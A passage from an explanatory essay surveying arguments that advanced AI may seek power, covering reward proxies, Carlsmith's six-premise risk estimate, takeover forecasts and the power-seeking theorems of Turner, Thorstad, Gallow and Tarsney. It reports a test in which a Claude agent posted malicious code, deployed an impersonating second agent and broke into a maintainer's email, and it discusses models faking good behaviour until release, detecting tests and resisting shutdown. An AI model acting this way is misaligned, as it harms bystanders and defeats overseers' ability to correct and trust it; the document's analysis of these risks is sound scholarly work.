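The argument so far depends on the assumption that the agent has a bad goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis shows at most that a capable machine could have such a goal. To show that one might actually acquire it, proponents of this view cite two weaknesses in how developers train AI.

An AI agent can end up with the wrong goals when developers reward a proxy, a measure that stands in for what they want. OpenAI's 2016 blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* gives a well-known example. An AI in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. People respond to proxies in the same way. Carlsmith mentions railway builders who laid unnecessary track because they were paid by the mile.

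These failures are easy to fix in a simple game. They become harder to prevent as AI improves, because people value advanced AI partly for finding solutions they would not have thought of, and they can't easily block a loophole they haven't anticipated. The proxy can also be a person's approval. In another of Carlsmith's examples, people rated how well a simulated robot hand grasped an object, and the AI learned to position the hand so that it only looked like it was grasping the object.

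Paul Christiano helped invent the standard way of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument, from the Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, that this kind of training is a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score instead of teaching it to really help people. Getting a high score conflicts with helping people when a model can score higher by doing something that people would reject if they understood it.

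Christiano illustrated this with a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. While working as an agent on a challenge, Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email. Claude did this to complete the challenge, and nothing in this account suggests that it sought power for its own sake. The maintainer was an obstacle, and Omohundro's chess robot would treat someone reaching for its plug the same way. The incident shows that the reasoning in these thought experiments can occur in a real system, though one incident can't show how common such behaviour is.

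The other weakness is that even if developers reward exactly what they want, an AI can earn those rewards while pursuing a different goal. Suppose they train an AI to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. An AI that wants to reach the exit and an AI that wants to reach green arrows will earn the same rewards, so the developers can't use the rewards to work out which one they have. They will find out when they put the arrow somewhere else. In an older experiment that Carlsmith describes, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman let simulated creatures evolve in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past the age of reproduction, they would starve rather than leave them.

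Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect that training will sometimes produce the wrong goal. A rough substitute may be simpler to learn than the real goal. For example, people evolved a fear of injury long before anyone had the concept of a gene. A substitute may also give quicker feedback. Researchers training an AI on a difficult video game found that rewarding curiosity helped, because the AI rarely did well enough to learn from the game's own rewards.

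Another of his reasons is that an AI that understands its training has a reason to behave well until it is released, if it expects developers to release only well-behaved systems. Many different goals would give it this reason, and few of them involve caring about good behaviour for its own sake. By rewarding good behaviour, developers might therefore select a system that is pretending. Carlsmith is unsure how common this would be, since only systems with particular incentives would pretend and developers will probably be looking out for it. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano described a related problem in the lectures, saying that models can notice when somebody is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester is looking for.

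None of this makes a dangerous goal inevitable. Carlsmith calls it an open empirical question how often training goes wrong as it does in the maze example. He points out that the best-performing systems may be ones that really care about the standard they are meeting, and that developers might learn to read a system's goals from inside its network. A wrong goal can also be harmless, as with the boat that goes in circles. An AI that cares only about the next few minutes has little reason to accumulate power that would help it only years later. Carlsmith doubts that such short-term goals will protect us for long, because people will want AI to do long-term jobs such as running factories and companies.

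### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

Carlsmith's report is unusual in setting out the whole argument as six premises. To estimate the chance that all six would be true by 2070, he estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power would help it, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking | 65% |
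| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

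Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His two lowest figures are for the difficulty of building safe systems and for the step from serious damage to the loss of human control. He expects it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power, but an AI in use only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and companies have reasons not to release a system they distrust. He also notes that $1 trillion in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but far from the end of human control. People might respond to damage on that scale with new laws and international agreements, as they cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

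Pinker's calculation, which also has six steps, reaches a much lower figure than Carlsmith's if each step has a 50% chance. But Pinker's AI has to kill everyone and carry out its plan flawlessly, while Carlsmith's premises allow for many AI systems, repeated failures and a disaster that most people survive. Carlsmith also says his total is a minimum for the probability of this kind of disaster, since AI could take power in ways that don't fit all six premises.

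The exact result deserves little weight. When Carlsmith tried pessimistic and optimistic figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Yudkowsky has warned that long lists of premises tend to produce low probabilities, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

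The list is still useful for seeing where people disagree. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has settled the first two premises, but accepts Carlsmith's other estimates, would get 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. They might also raise the 40% figure for the difficulty of building safe systems, because Carlsmith chose it allowing for up to fifty years of research on the problem.

### The position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

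Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further, writing that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such a machine would be lethal. They think governments could still prevent this if they respond aggressively enough.

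People who hold this view are confident largely because they expect AI to far surpass humans. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

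Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn each result immediately. Pinker's point about slow experiments still applies to biology and war.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put the case to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025). In his account, current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. Such an AI's ideal world would have little in common with a world that people would like, and a superintelligent AI could create the world it prefers.

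This view requires both that training tends to give AIs goals other than the intended ones and that slightly wrong goals are about as deadly as very wrong ones. An AI that cared about people slightly too little, or that had picked up some odd tastes alongside a firm rule against killing, would have the wrong goals but might leave us alive. In the shutdown example, an agent with an imperfect goal still complied when it disliked resisting enough. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find options so extreme that small differences in values would lead to enormous differences in outcome. That may be true of an agent that pursues a single goal as far as possible, but it is less clear for an agent with many moderate goals and some firm limits.

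Carlsmith's talk considers the more hopeful possibility that AIs might be fairly human-like by default because of how people train them. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he sketches a plan that begins by getting an AI to follow instructions where this is safe to test. Developers would then need good reason to expect the same behaviour on "dangerous inputs", his term for situations in which the AI could successfully go rogue. They can't test those directly, because a failure might be irreversible. Carlsmith thinks careful study of how AIs apply what they learn to new situations could give them enough confidence, whereas the institute expects anything like the present level of understanding to be fatally inadequate.

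### Disagreements among people who hold this view

Estimates of the danger vary widely, even among people who accept the basic argument. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% was for the period up to 2070. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano told the audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high and, if development continued as fast as possible, "something like a coin flip". Days later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

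Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that an American president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die. His claim is weaker than the institute's because he also allows for a takeover in which people survive but don't control their future.

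They also differ about how the problem might be solved. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. Carlsmith also wants to use AI for safety research. This plan depends on trusting AIs that are good enough to do the research but not yet good enough to take over, and on having time to check their work. Christiano therefore wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models now, and to resume only when they have the security and institutions to slow down reliably later.

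The speed of progress matters to all of these estimates. Bensinger and colleagues expect self-improving AIs to get better at improving themselves, which could quickly take them from human ability to far beyond it. Carlsmith places less weight on such a leap, or on a single AI dominating the world. If progress is gradual, weaker systems will fail first and people will have a chance to learn from the failures. But he warns that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until it had a better chance of success, so an absence of failures would not prove the problem was solved.

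Omohundro and Carlsmith also disagree in theory about how rational an AI has to be to be dangerous. Omohundro expects advanced AIs to turn their goals into utility functions and to behave more and more like the ideal agents of economics. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he gives the example of a robot that likes both chess and draughts and has to decide how much each is worth to it. Carlsmith avoids relying on this theory. His argument requires only a system that plans towards a bad goal and understands the world well enough to see that power would help. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim with possible exceptions, and lists it among the parts of his argument most likely to mislead. His reason is that a system might plan well enough to be useful, but not consistently enough for anyone to predict that it would seek power.

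## Does rationality lead to power-seeking on a catastrophic scale?

Having power helps with almost any goal, since power is the ability to achieve goals. Further argument is needed to show that a rational agent would seek power, and still more to show that it would seek enough to be catastrophic for humanity. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to settle parts of this question mathematically, mostly by working out what an agent would do if its goals were chosen at random.

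### Counting outcomes

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and pick any of nine others. We don't know what the agent wants, so we can assign each of the ten outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so a rational agent would accept shutdown one time in ten and stay on the other nine.

Resisting shutdown may leave the agent worse off. If the loss is 0.2, the agent stays on in about 70% of cases, because the best of the nine outcomes now has to beat shutdown by more than 0.2. If the loss is 0.5, it stays on in about 40% of cases. Even in this example, which is very favourable to the idea that agents resist shutdown, how often they do so depends heavily on the size of the loss.

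The count also depends on how we divide the future into outcomes. If we treated the nine outcomes in which the machine stays on as one outcome with a single random value, shutdown would be best half the time.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, such as the positions in a board game. At each step, the agent's action determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, and its reward depends on the state it is in. The reward function, which gives the reward for every state, represents the agent's goal. Later rewards count for less. With a discount rate (γ) of 0.9, a reward is worth 90% as much one step later and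 81% as much two steps later. The theorems are about optimal agents, which always maximize their expected total discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (V − R)

V is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from that state. R is the reward for the starting state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front converts a total over the whole future into an average per step.

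In their main example, an agent stands in a hallway. It can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. It cannot come back. Each room has a top spot and a bottom spot. In the right-hand room the agent can stay at either spot. In the left-hand room it can stay at the bottom, but if it goes to the top it has to leave again on the next step. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as about the next step, the formula gives these results:

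| Where the agent goes | What it can do there | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Left-hand room | Stay at the bottom, or alternate between top and bottom | 0.58 |
| Right-hand room | Stay at the top or the bottom, or alternate | 0.67 |

The power of shutdown is 0.5 because the agent gets one random reward forever, which averages 0.5. In the right-hand room, the agent can choose the better of two random rewards, which averages two-thirds.

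Turner and colleagues wanted to show that this holds for "most" reward functions. Because there are infinitely many of those, they took any one reward function and considered every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. They say that most reward functions favour an option if, for any starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour that option as favour the alternative.

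Suppose both spots in the left-hand room have a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. The agent should go left. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms, it should go right. This swap turns every reward function that favours the left-hand room into one that favours the right-hand room, but some reward functions that favour the right-hand room still favour it after the swap. For example, suppose the top right spot is worth 1, the bottom left spot 0.7, and everything else 0. A patient agent goes right and stays at the top. After the swap, the top left spot is worth 1 and the bottom right spot 0.7. The agent still goes right, because in the left-hand room it could collect the 1 only every other step.

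Two of their theorems generalise this example. The first is that, for most reward functions, a state has at least as much power as another if the futures it allows include a copy of the futures the other allows. (A copy has the same pattern of choices but involves different places.) The second is that, if two actions lead into separate regions that the agent has no other way of entering, and one region contains a copy of the other, then entering the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. So going right tends to be better than going left, and both tend to be better than shutting down.

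Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent avoids ending up in any one inescapable state, and shutdown is usually inescapable. In Pac-Man, the player therefore tends to avoid the ghosts, even though most of the reward functions are unrelated to the game's score.

The theorems do not make power-seeking optimal by definition. In another of their examples, the route that gives the agent more power (0.75 against 0.67) is the best one for only a third of random goals, because for the rest it is a detour. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say that they do not yet understand when seeking power means taking it from others. Their results also don't prove that a superintelligent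 AI would seek power, since real trained systems are rarely optimal.

### Wanting power and wanting too much of it

Thorstad argues that even if theorems like these are correct, they support much less than the argument for catastrophe requires. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- **Goal realization:** having power would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
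- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Goal realization is easy to accept, at least roughly, although Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. But goal realization does not imply goal pursuit. Thorstad would find money useful for many things, but also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a much stronger claim still. Most people want some money, few would seriously hurt others to get a lot of it, and hardly anyone is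 trying to take over the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the idea unappealing.

The analogy shows that a rational agent can pass up a great deal of power, but not that an AI would, because an AI might lack the values that hold Thorstad back. Output, the system whose only goal was tonnes of product from its chemical plant, would rob the bank if it expected the money to increase production by more than the robbery would reduce it.

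A common reply is that developers will probably build misaligned systems, and that these systems will want too much power. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To be dangerous in the relevant way, an AI would have to care far too little about humans losing control, or care so much about something else that gaining it could outweigh that loss.

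Suppose an AI counts humans losing control as a loss of 1,000 and each paperclip as a gain of 1. It would leave people in control if taking over let it make only 500 more paperclips, but it would take over if that let it make a million more. Its concern for people is large but fixed, while the value it gets from paperclips grows with the number it makes. This is why people who fear AI worry about goals that can always use more resources. An AI wouldn't take control for the sake of more paperclips if its interest in them faded after the first hundred, or if it treated human control as something it must never trade away. Thorstad objects that nobody has shown which kind of AI we should expect.

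### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are about avoiding shutdown, not seeking power on a catastrophic scale. A machine's reluctance to be shut down matters most if it is already doing something terrible, and a machine trying to save whales also has a reason to stay on. Their definition of power has the same limitation, because an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might include helping people. They could reply that keeping many options open requires taking everyone's resources, but a world without people might offer fewer options, since there would be nobody to interact with. An agent can also want options without wanting them enough to cause a catastrophe.

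This seems right about what the theorems prove. Still, a machine that resists shutdown has already taken some power from the people who wanted to shut it down and removed their main way of correcting it if its goals turn out to be bad.

Another objection is that the danger would be easy to fix if it came from counting options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can go from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, so by the theorem it tends to be optimal to go there. Similarly, if we add ninety Dreamland states to the ten outcomes in the counting example and give all hundred random values, a Dreamland state is best nine times out of ten.

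Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options. They can accept that most agents would choose to count sheep, which would mean we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and would value them about equally. Thorstad is somewhat sympathetic to that answer, but points out that it gives up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

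The answer about sophisticated agents is surely right, and people who fear AI can give it without weakening their case. An agent that wants paperclips gets none in Dreamland, however many possible futures there are there, so it has a reason to stay out. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and it doesn't involve counting states. But it assumes that the agent wants something in the outside world that it can help to bring about. Dreamland shows that the number of possible futures isn't enough to justify this assumption.

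Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave. In the example with the two rooms, suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, both spots in the left-hand room at 2, both spots in the right-hand room at 1, and the hallway and the doorways at 0. In the order Thorstad uses, its values are (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a spot in the right-hand room, we get (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the agent goes right. If we swap it with the bottom left spot instead, we get (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and the agent goes left. For an agent that cares about its long-run average, staying on is strictly better in about 72% of all the possible rearrangements, and shutdown is strictly better in about 19%. (The rest are ties.)

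But the agent acts on its actual values, and it values shutdown most. The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make Thorstad a robber, but it isn't just luck that they aren't swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options makes three-quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

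More theorems of the same kind can't answer this objection, because a count of possible goals predicts behaviour only if the process that produces agents picks goals in roughly the way the count assumes. But Thorstad's comparison also has a gap. People who help old ladies across the street grew up among other people and share most of those people's instincts, whereas Thorstad simply expects that a superintelligence would need "far less than perfect" moral learning to see that it should not disempower humanity. As Dung argued about moral truth, a superintelligence could see this and still not care.

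### What a random goal does and does not favour

Thorstad disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would have random desires. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants it and asks whether the superintelligence would then be likely to seek survival, resources and the other things on Bostrom's list.

Gallow describes the agent's desires by giving every way the whole world might turn out a number for how much the agent likes it. No world has a higher expected number than any other, high and low numbers are equally likely, and knowing the number for one world gives no information about the number for another. Two worlds count as different if the agent acts differently in them, even if everything else is the same. This matters because an agent that likes calculating digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to disempower humanity.

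An agent with desires like these is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. But when it has three or more options, Gallow finds three biases.

The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over its possible results, and averages of random numbers are less often extreme than the numbers themselves, so a gamble is less likely to be the best of several options (or the worst). The expected utility of a coin toss between two outcomes varies about 71% as much as the utility of a certain outcome, and that of a gamble among ten equally likely outcomes varies about 32% as much.

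The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing its desires now would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever it prefers. Changing them is better only if it now prefers getting *a* with new desires to getting either *a* or *b* with its present ones. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be best, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow thinks goal preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and it fits Dung's explanation of why Output would refuse to adopt Health's goal. Other philosophers dispute it; *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, for instance, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

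Finally, the agent prefers actions that could lead to more choices later. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking a prize ends the game. The agent takes the first prize only if it likes that prize better than the other nine, which happens one time in ten. Gallow agrees that this argument has some merit, since it is the counting example again, but denies that it amounts to a preference for survival. For example, suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying and the same choice again if it lives. Playing could lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

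Gallow considers these biases too weak to make catastrophe the default outcome. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, an AI could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but unlikely to do either. It is also unclear whether the biases favor attacking humanity. The result of an attack would depend on how people responded, which would leave a lot to chance, and a world without other agents might present fewer choices. Replying to commenters on a draft, Gallow added that the biases can conflict. An early action that opens up many plans is more attractive for that reason, but less attractive if those plans are less predictable. Gallow had "no idea" which effect would be stronger.

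Some of these results are less reassuring than they look. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans, and nine of them start with acquiring a computer. As Gallow proves, any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but the best plan still starts with acquiring a computer nine times out of ten. Safety depends on how many of the good plans include a dangerous step.

The assumption about desires is also strange. If an agent loves a world with a million paperclips, we would expect it to love a world with a million and one, but Gallow's agent might hate it. An agent with separate, unrelated feelings about every possible world hardly has a goal in the ordinary sense, so its behaviour is poor evidence about agents that do have goals. This counts against using random desires to show either that AI is dangerous or that it is not.

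### When power can be ranked

Tarsney considers Gallow's argument and an earlier version of Thorstad's, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and defends part of the original claim. Tarsney models an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some forks and chance determines it at others, and each path ends in a final outcome. Any plan for getting through the tree therefore gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

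Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random, with weaker assumptions than Gallow's. Tarsney assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, that no assignment is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so the agent may like similar outcomes to a similar degree.

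Suppose one branch offers every lottery that another offers, plus some extra ones. The agent can't do worse by taking the branch with the extra lotteries, and it might do better. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the range of lotteries is wider in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take that branch, because it can slightly improve on any lottery it would have chosen on the other branch by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the branch with the wider range.

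Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense. If the agent is destroyed, only one lottery is left, which is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, but it could also do other things. Free information never reduces power, since the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power plausibly widen the range of lotteries in many directions, though Tarsney admits that this requires some idealisation.

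Gallow considers results of this sort nearly trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then it is useful, but so is the ability to dance the Macarena if that requires no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that the results are substantive because they also show that agents will make sacrifices to gain power.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they define outcomes differently. In Gallow's model, every world in which the agent accepts shutdown differs from every world in which it resists, because the agent may care about having resisted. So neither option ever includes all the outcomes the other offers. In Tarsney's model, two paths that lead to the same result are equally good. Tarsney accepts that an agent could dislike power-seeking in itself, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it just as likely to be drawn to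 power-seeking as to dislike it. That is reasonable under complete ignorance, but developers know something about their agents and can try to train them to dislike power-seeking.

Tarsney also proves that power often fails to predict what an agent will do. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has to choose between two kinds of control. A veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with a 1 in 9 chance. A boost lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving each of the other nine with a 1 in 12 chance.

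| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the veto because it only wants to avoid one disaster, while the hard-to-please agent takes the boost. If we don't know which kind of agent we have, we can't say whether it is more likely to choose the veto or the boost. Tarsney shows that any complete ranking of situations by power will fail to predict the choice in cases like this. This is a serious limitation because most real choices involve trade-offs.

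An agent with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, doesn't need to choose between a veto and a boost, because it can have the outcome it likes best. Every expected-utility maximiser therefore ranks absolute power at least as high as any other situation, so the difficulty of comparing vetoes with boosts disappears when an agent has a chance of absolute power. Nobody could have absolute power in practice, but Tarsney points out that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

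How much an agent would risk to seize nearly absolute power depends on what it expects otherwise. Suppose its utilities run from 0 to 1 and it expects 0.3 if it leaves people in charge. An attempt is worth almost 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, so the agent should try if its chance of success is above about 30%. If it expected 0.95 from leaving people in charge, it would need a chance of about 95%. This is the reasoning behind Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems make contracts, since an AI that benefits from peace has more to lose. Tarsney adds that the attraction of power may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world with many strong agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying for it is dangerous.

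More power for one agent does not always mean less for others. In Tarsney's example, a group of very deferential friends are ordering a pizza. Any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. They would lose that power as soon as two of them insisted on different toppings. Similarly, an AI would have a reason to disempower people if they wanted something different from what it wanted and were willing and able to stop it, but wanting power would not be a sufficient reason by itself.

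### Agents that people have trained

Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so it matters a lot whether similar results hold for trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that they do in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent a goal under which all its behavior in training was optimal. Many goals can meet this condition, just as wanting the exit and wanting green arrows both fitted the agent's behavior in the training mazes.

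Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where none of the states it can reach, including shutdown, came up in training. A goal that favours shutdown here must reward it more than any state the agent could keep returning to, because otherwise the agent would do better to carry on and collect that state's reward repeatedly. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the swap affects only states the agent has never seen. If there are *n* states to swap with, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to *n* goals that do not, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown. With nine such states, this is nine goals in ten, as in the counting example.

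This is a partial reply to Thorstad. Training can rule out many rearrangements of an agent's values, but not those that differ only in situations the agent has never met. However, the proof also assumes that training picks at random among the remaining goals. This is the most important of the simplifying assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. Someone with a decent upbringing would be unlikely to harm Thorstad's old lady, even on a street they had never visited, because people apply what they have learned to new situations in fairly regular ways. Trained networks do too, though not always in the way their trainers intended.

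The proof also assumes that shutdown is new to the agent. If developers included many shutdowns in training and rewarded the agent for accepting them, they would determine at least part of how it values shutdown, and the swap could no longer be made freely. The agent might still resist forms of shutdown unlike those in training, or accept shutdown only because it expected a penalty for resisting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that this second problem could reinforce itself, because rewarding the good behaviour would strengthen the bad goals behind it. This requires that the agent already has bad goals, and that training has not replaced them with better ones before it learns to behave well just to avoid penalties.

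Arguments like these can apply to agents that are not perfectly rational. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the original result from optimal agents to many other kinds of agent. The extended result requires, roughly, that changing some setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. When such an agent faces a choice where one option leads to more outcomes than the other, more of its possible settings will lead it to choose that option. This makes the results harder to dismiss on the grounds that real AI is not optimal, but it does not answer Thorstad's objection, because the argument still needs an account of which settings are likely.

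Turner has since become more doubtful that the early theorems apply to real systems. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, he has argued that trained agents don't generally try to maximise their reward, so the behaviour that would maximise it is a poor guide to what they will do.

### What would settle it

*The Veto Variable* reports that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking in optimal agents with symmetric reward distributions, in agents whose learned goals fit their training, and in small simulated grid worlds. It is still "an open empirical question" whether the most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as a cost.

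Researchers could test this by varying what an agent gains from staying on. They could give the same agent many different tasks, some that it could finish after a shutdown and some that it could not, and vary how much each task matters and how likely resisting shutdown is to work. If the agent resisted more often when resisting was more useful, across very different tasks, that would be good evidence that it was reasoning as Omohundro and Bostrom predict. If its resistance depended mainly on how the researchers worded the instructions, the better explanation might be that it had learned to resist from stories about robots.

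Evidence of that kind would support the claim that AIs pursue goals, but not that they would cause a catastrophe to achieve them. An AI might copy itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown and still refuse to hurt anyone to keep running. To learn whether it would go further, researchers would have to increase the harm to people step by step and see where it stopped. They would also want to compare whether newer, more capable systems stop earlier or later than older ones. The Claude agent that broke into a maintainer's email to complete a challenge went ahead despite a small harm to one person, but that is little evidence of what it would have done if the harm had been large.

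These experiments are limited because no one can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, and Christiano says that models already notice when somebody is testing them. Good behaviour in a test would be stronger evidence if researchers could also look inside the network and check that the system was not treating it as a test. Until then, people will disagree about how much evidence would justify concern. Thorstad thinks that governments and donors are acting on a worry without an argument strong enough to justify so much attention. Tarsney does not claim to have shown that AI is catastrophically risky, but remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about.

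## Will advanced AI systems be rational agents?

Tarsney's results, like the first theorems about power, describe agents that choose exactly as the standard theory requires, so we may learn little from them about AI systems that behave very differently. Some writers on AI safety have argued that advanced systems will have to maximise expected utility, because a capable agent that didn't would repeatedly give up things it wanted. Several philosophers think this argument fails. Researchers have also begun to measure how consistent real models are.

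### Money pumps

Suppose an AI agent that books holidays prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Athens, and Athens to Rome. It holds a ticket to Athens. A trader offers it a ticket to Paris in exchange for the Athens ticket and $1, and it accepts because it prefers Paris. It then pays $1 to swap Paris for Rome, and another $1 to swap Rome for Athens. It now has the ticket it started with and $3 less. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money, even though the agent preferred making each trade to refusing it. Philosophers call this a money pump.

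Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on a website of explanations, opens by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. Money pumps are the usual answer. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the theory of expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
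- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give it A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.

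The holiday agent breaks transitivity. Philosophers have designed similar traps for agents that break the other conditions, although the one for continuity is weaker. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however tiny, but this isn't a sure loss because the agent gets a lower risk of disaster in return.

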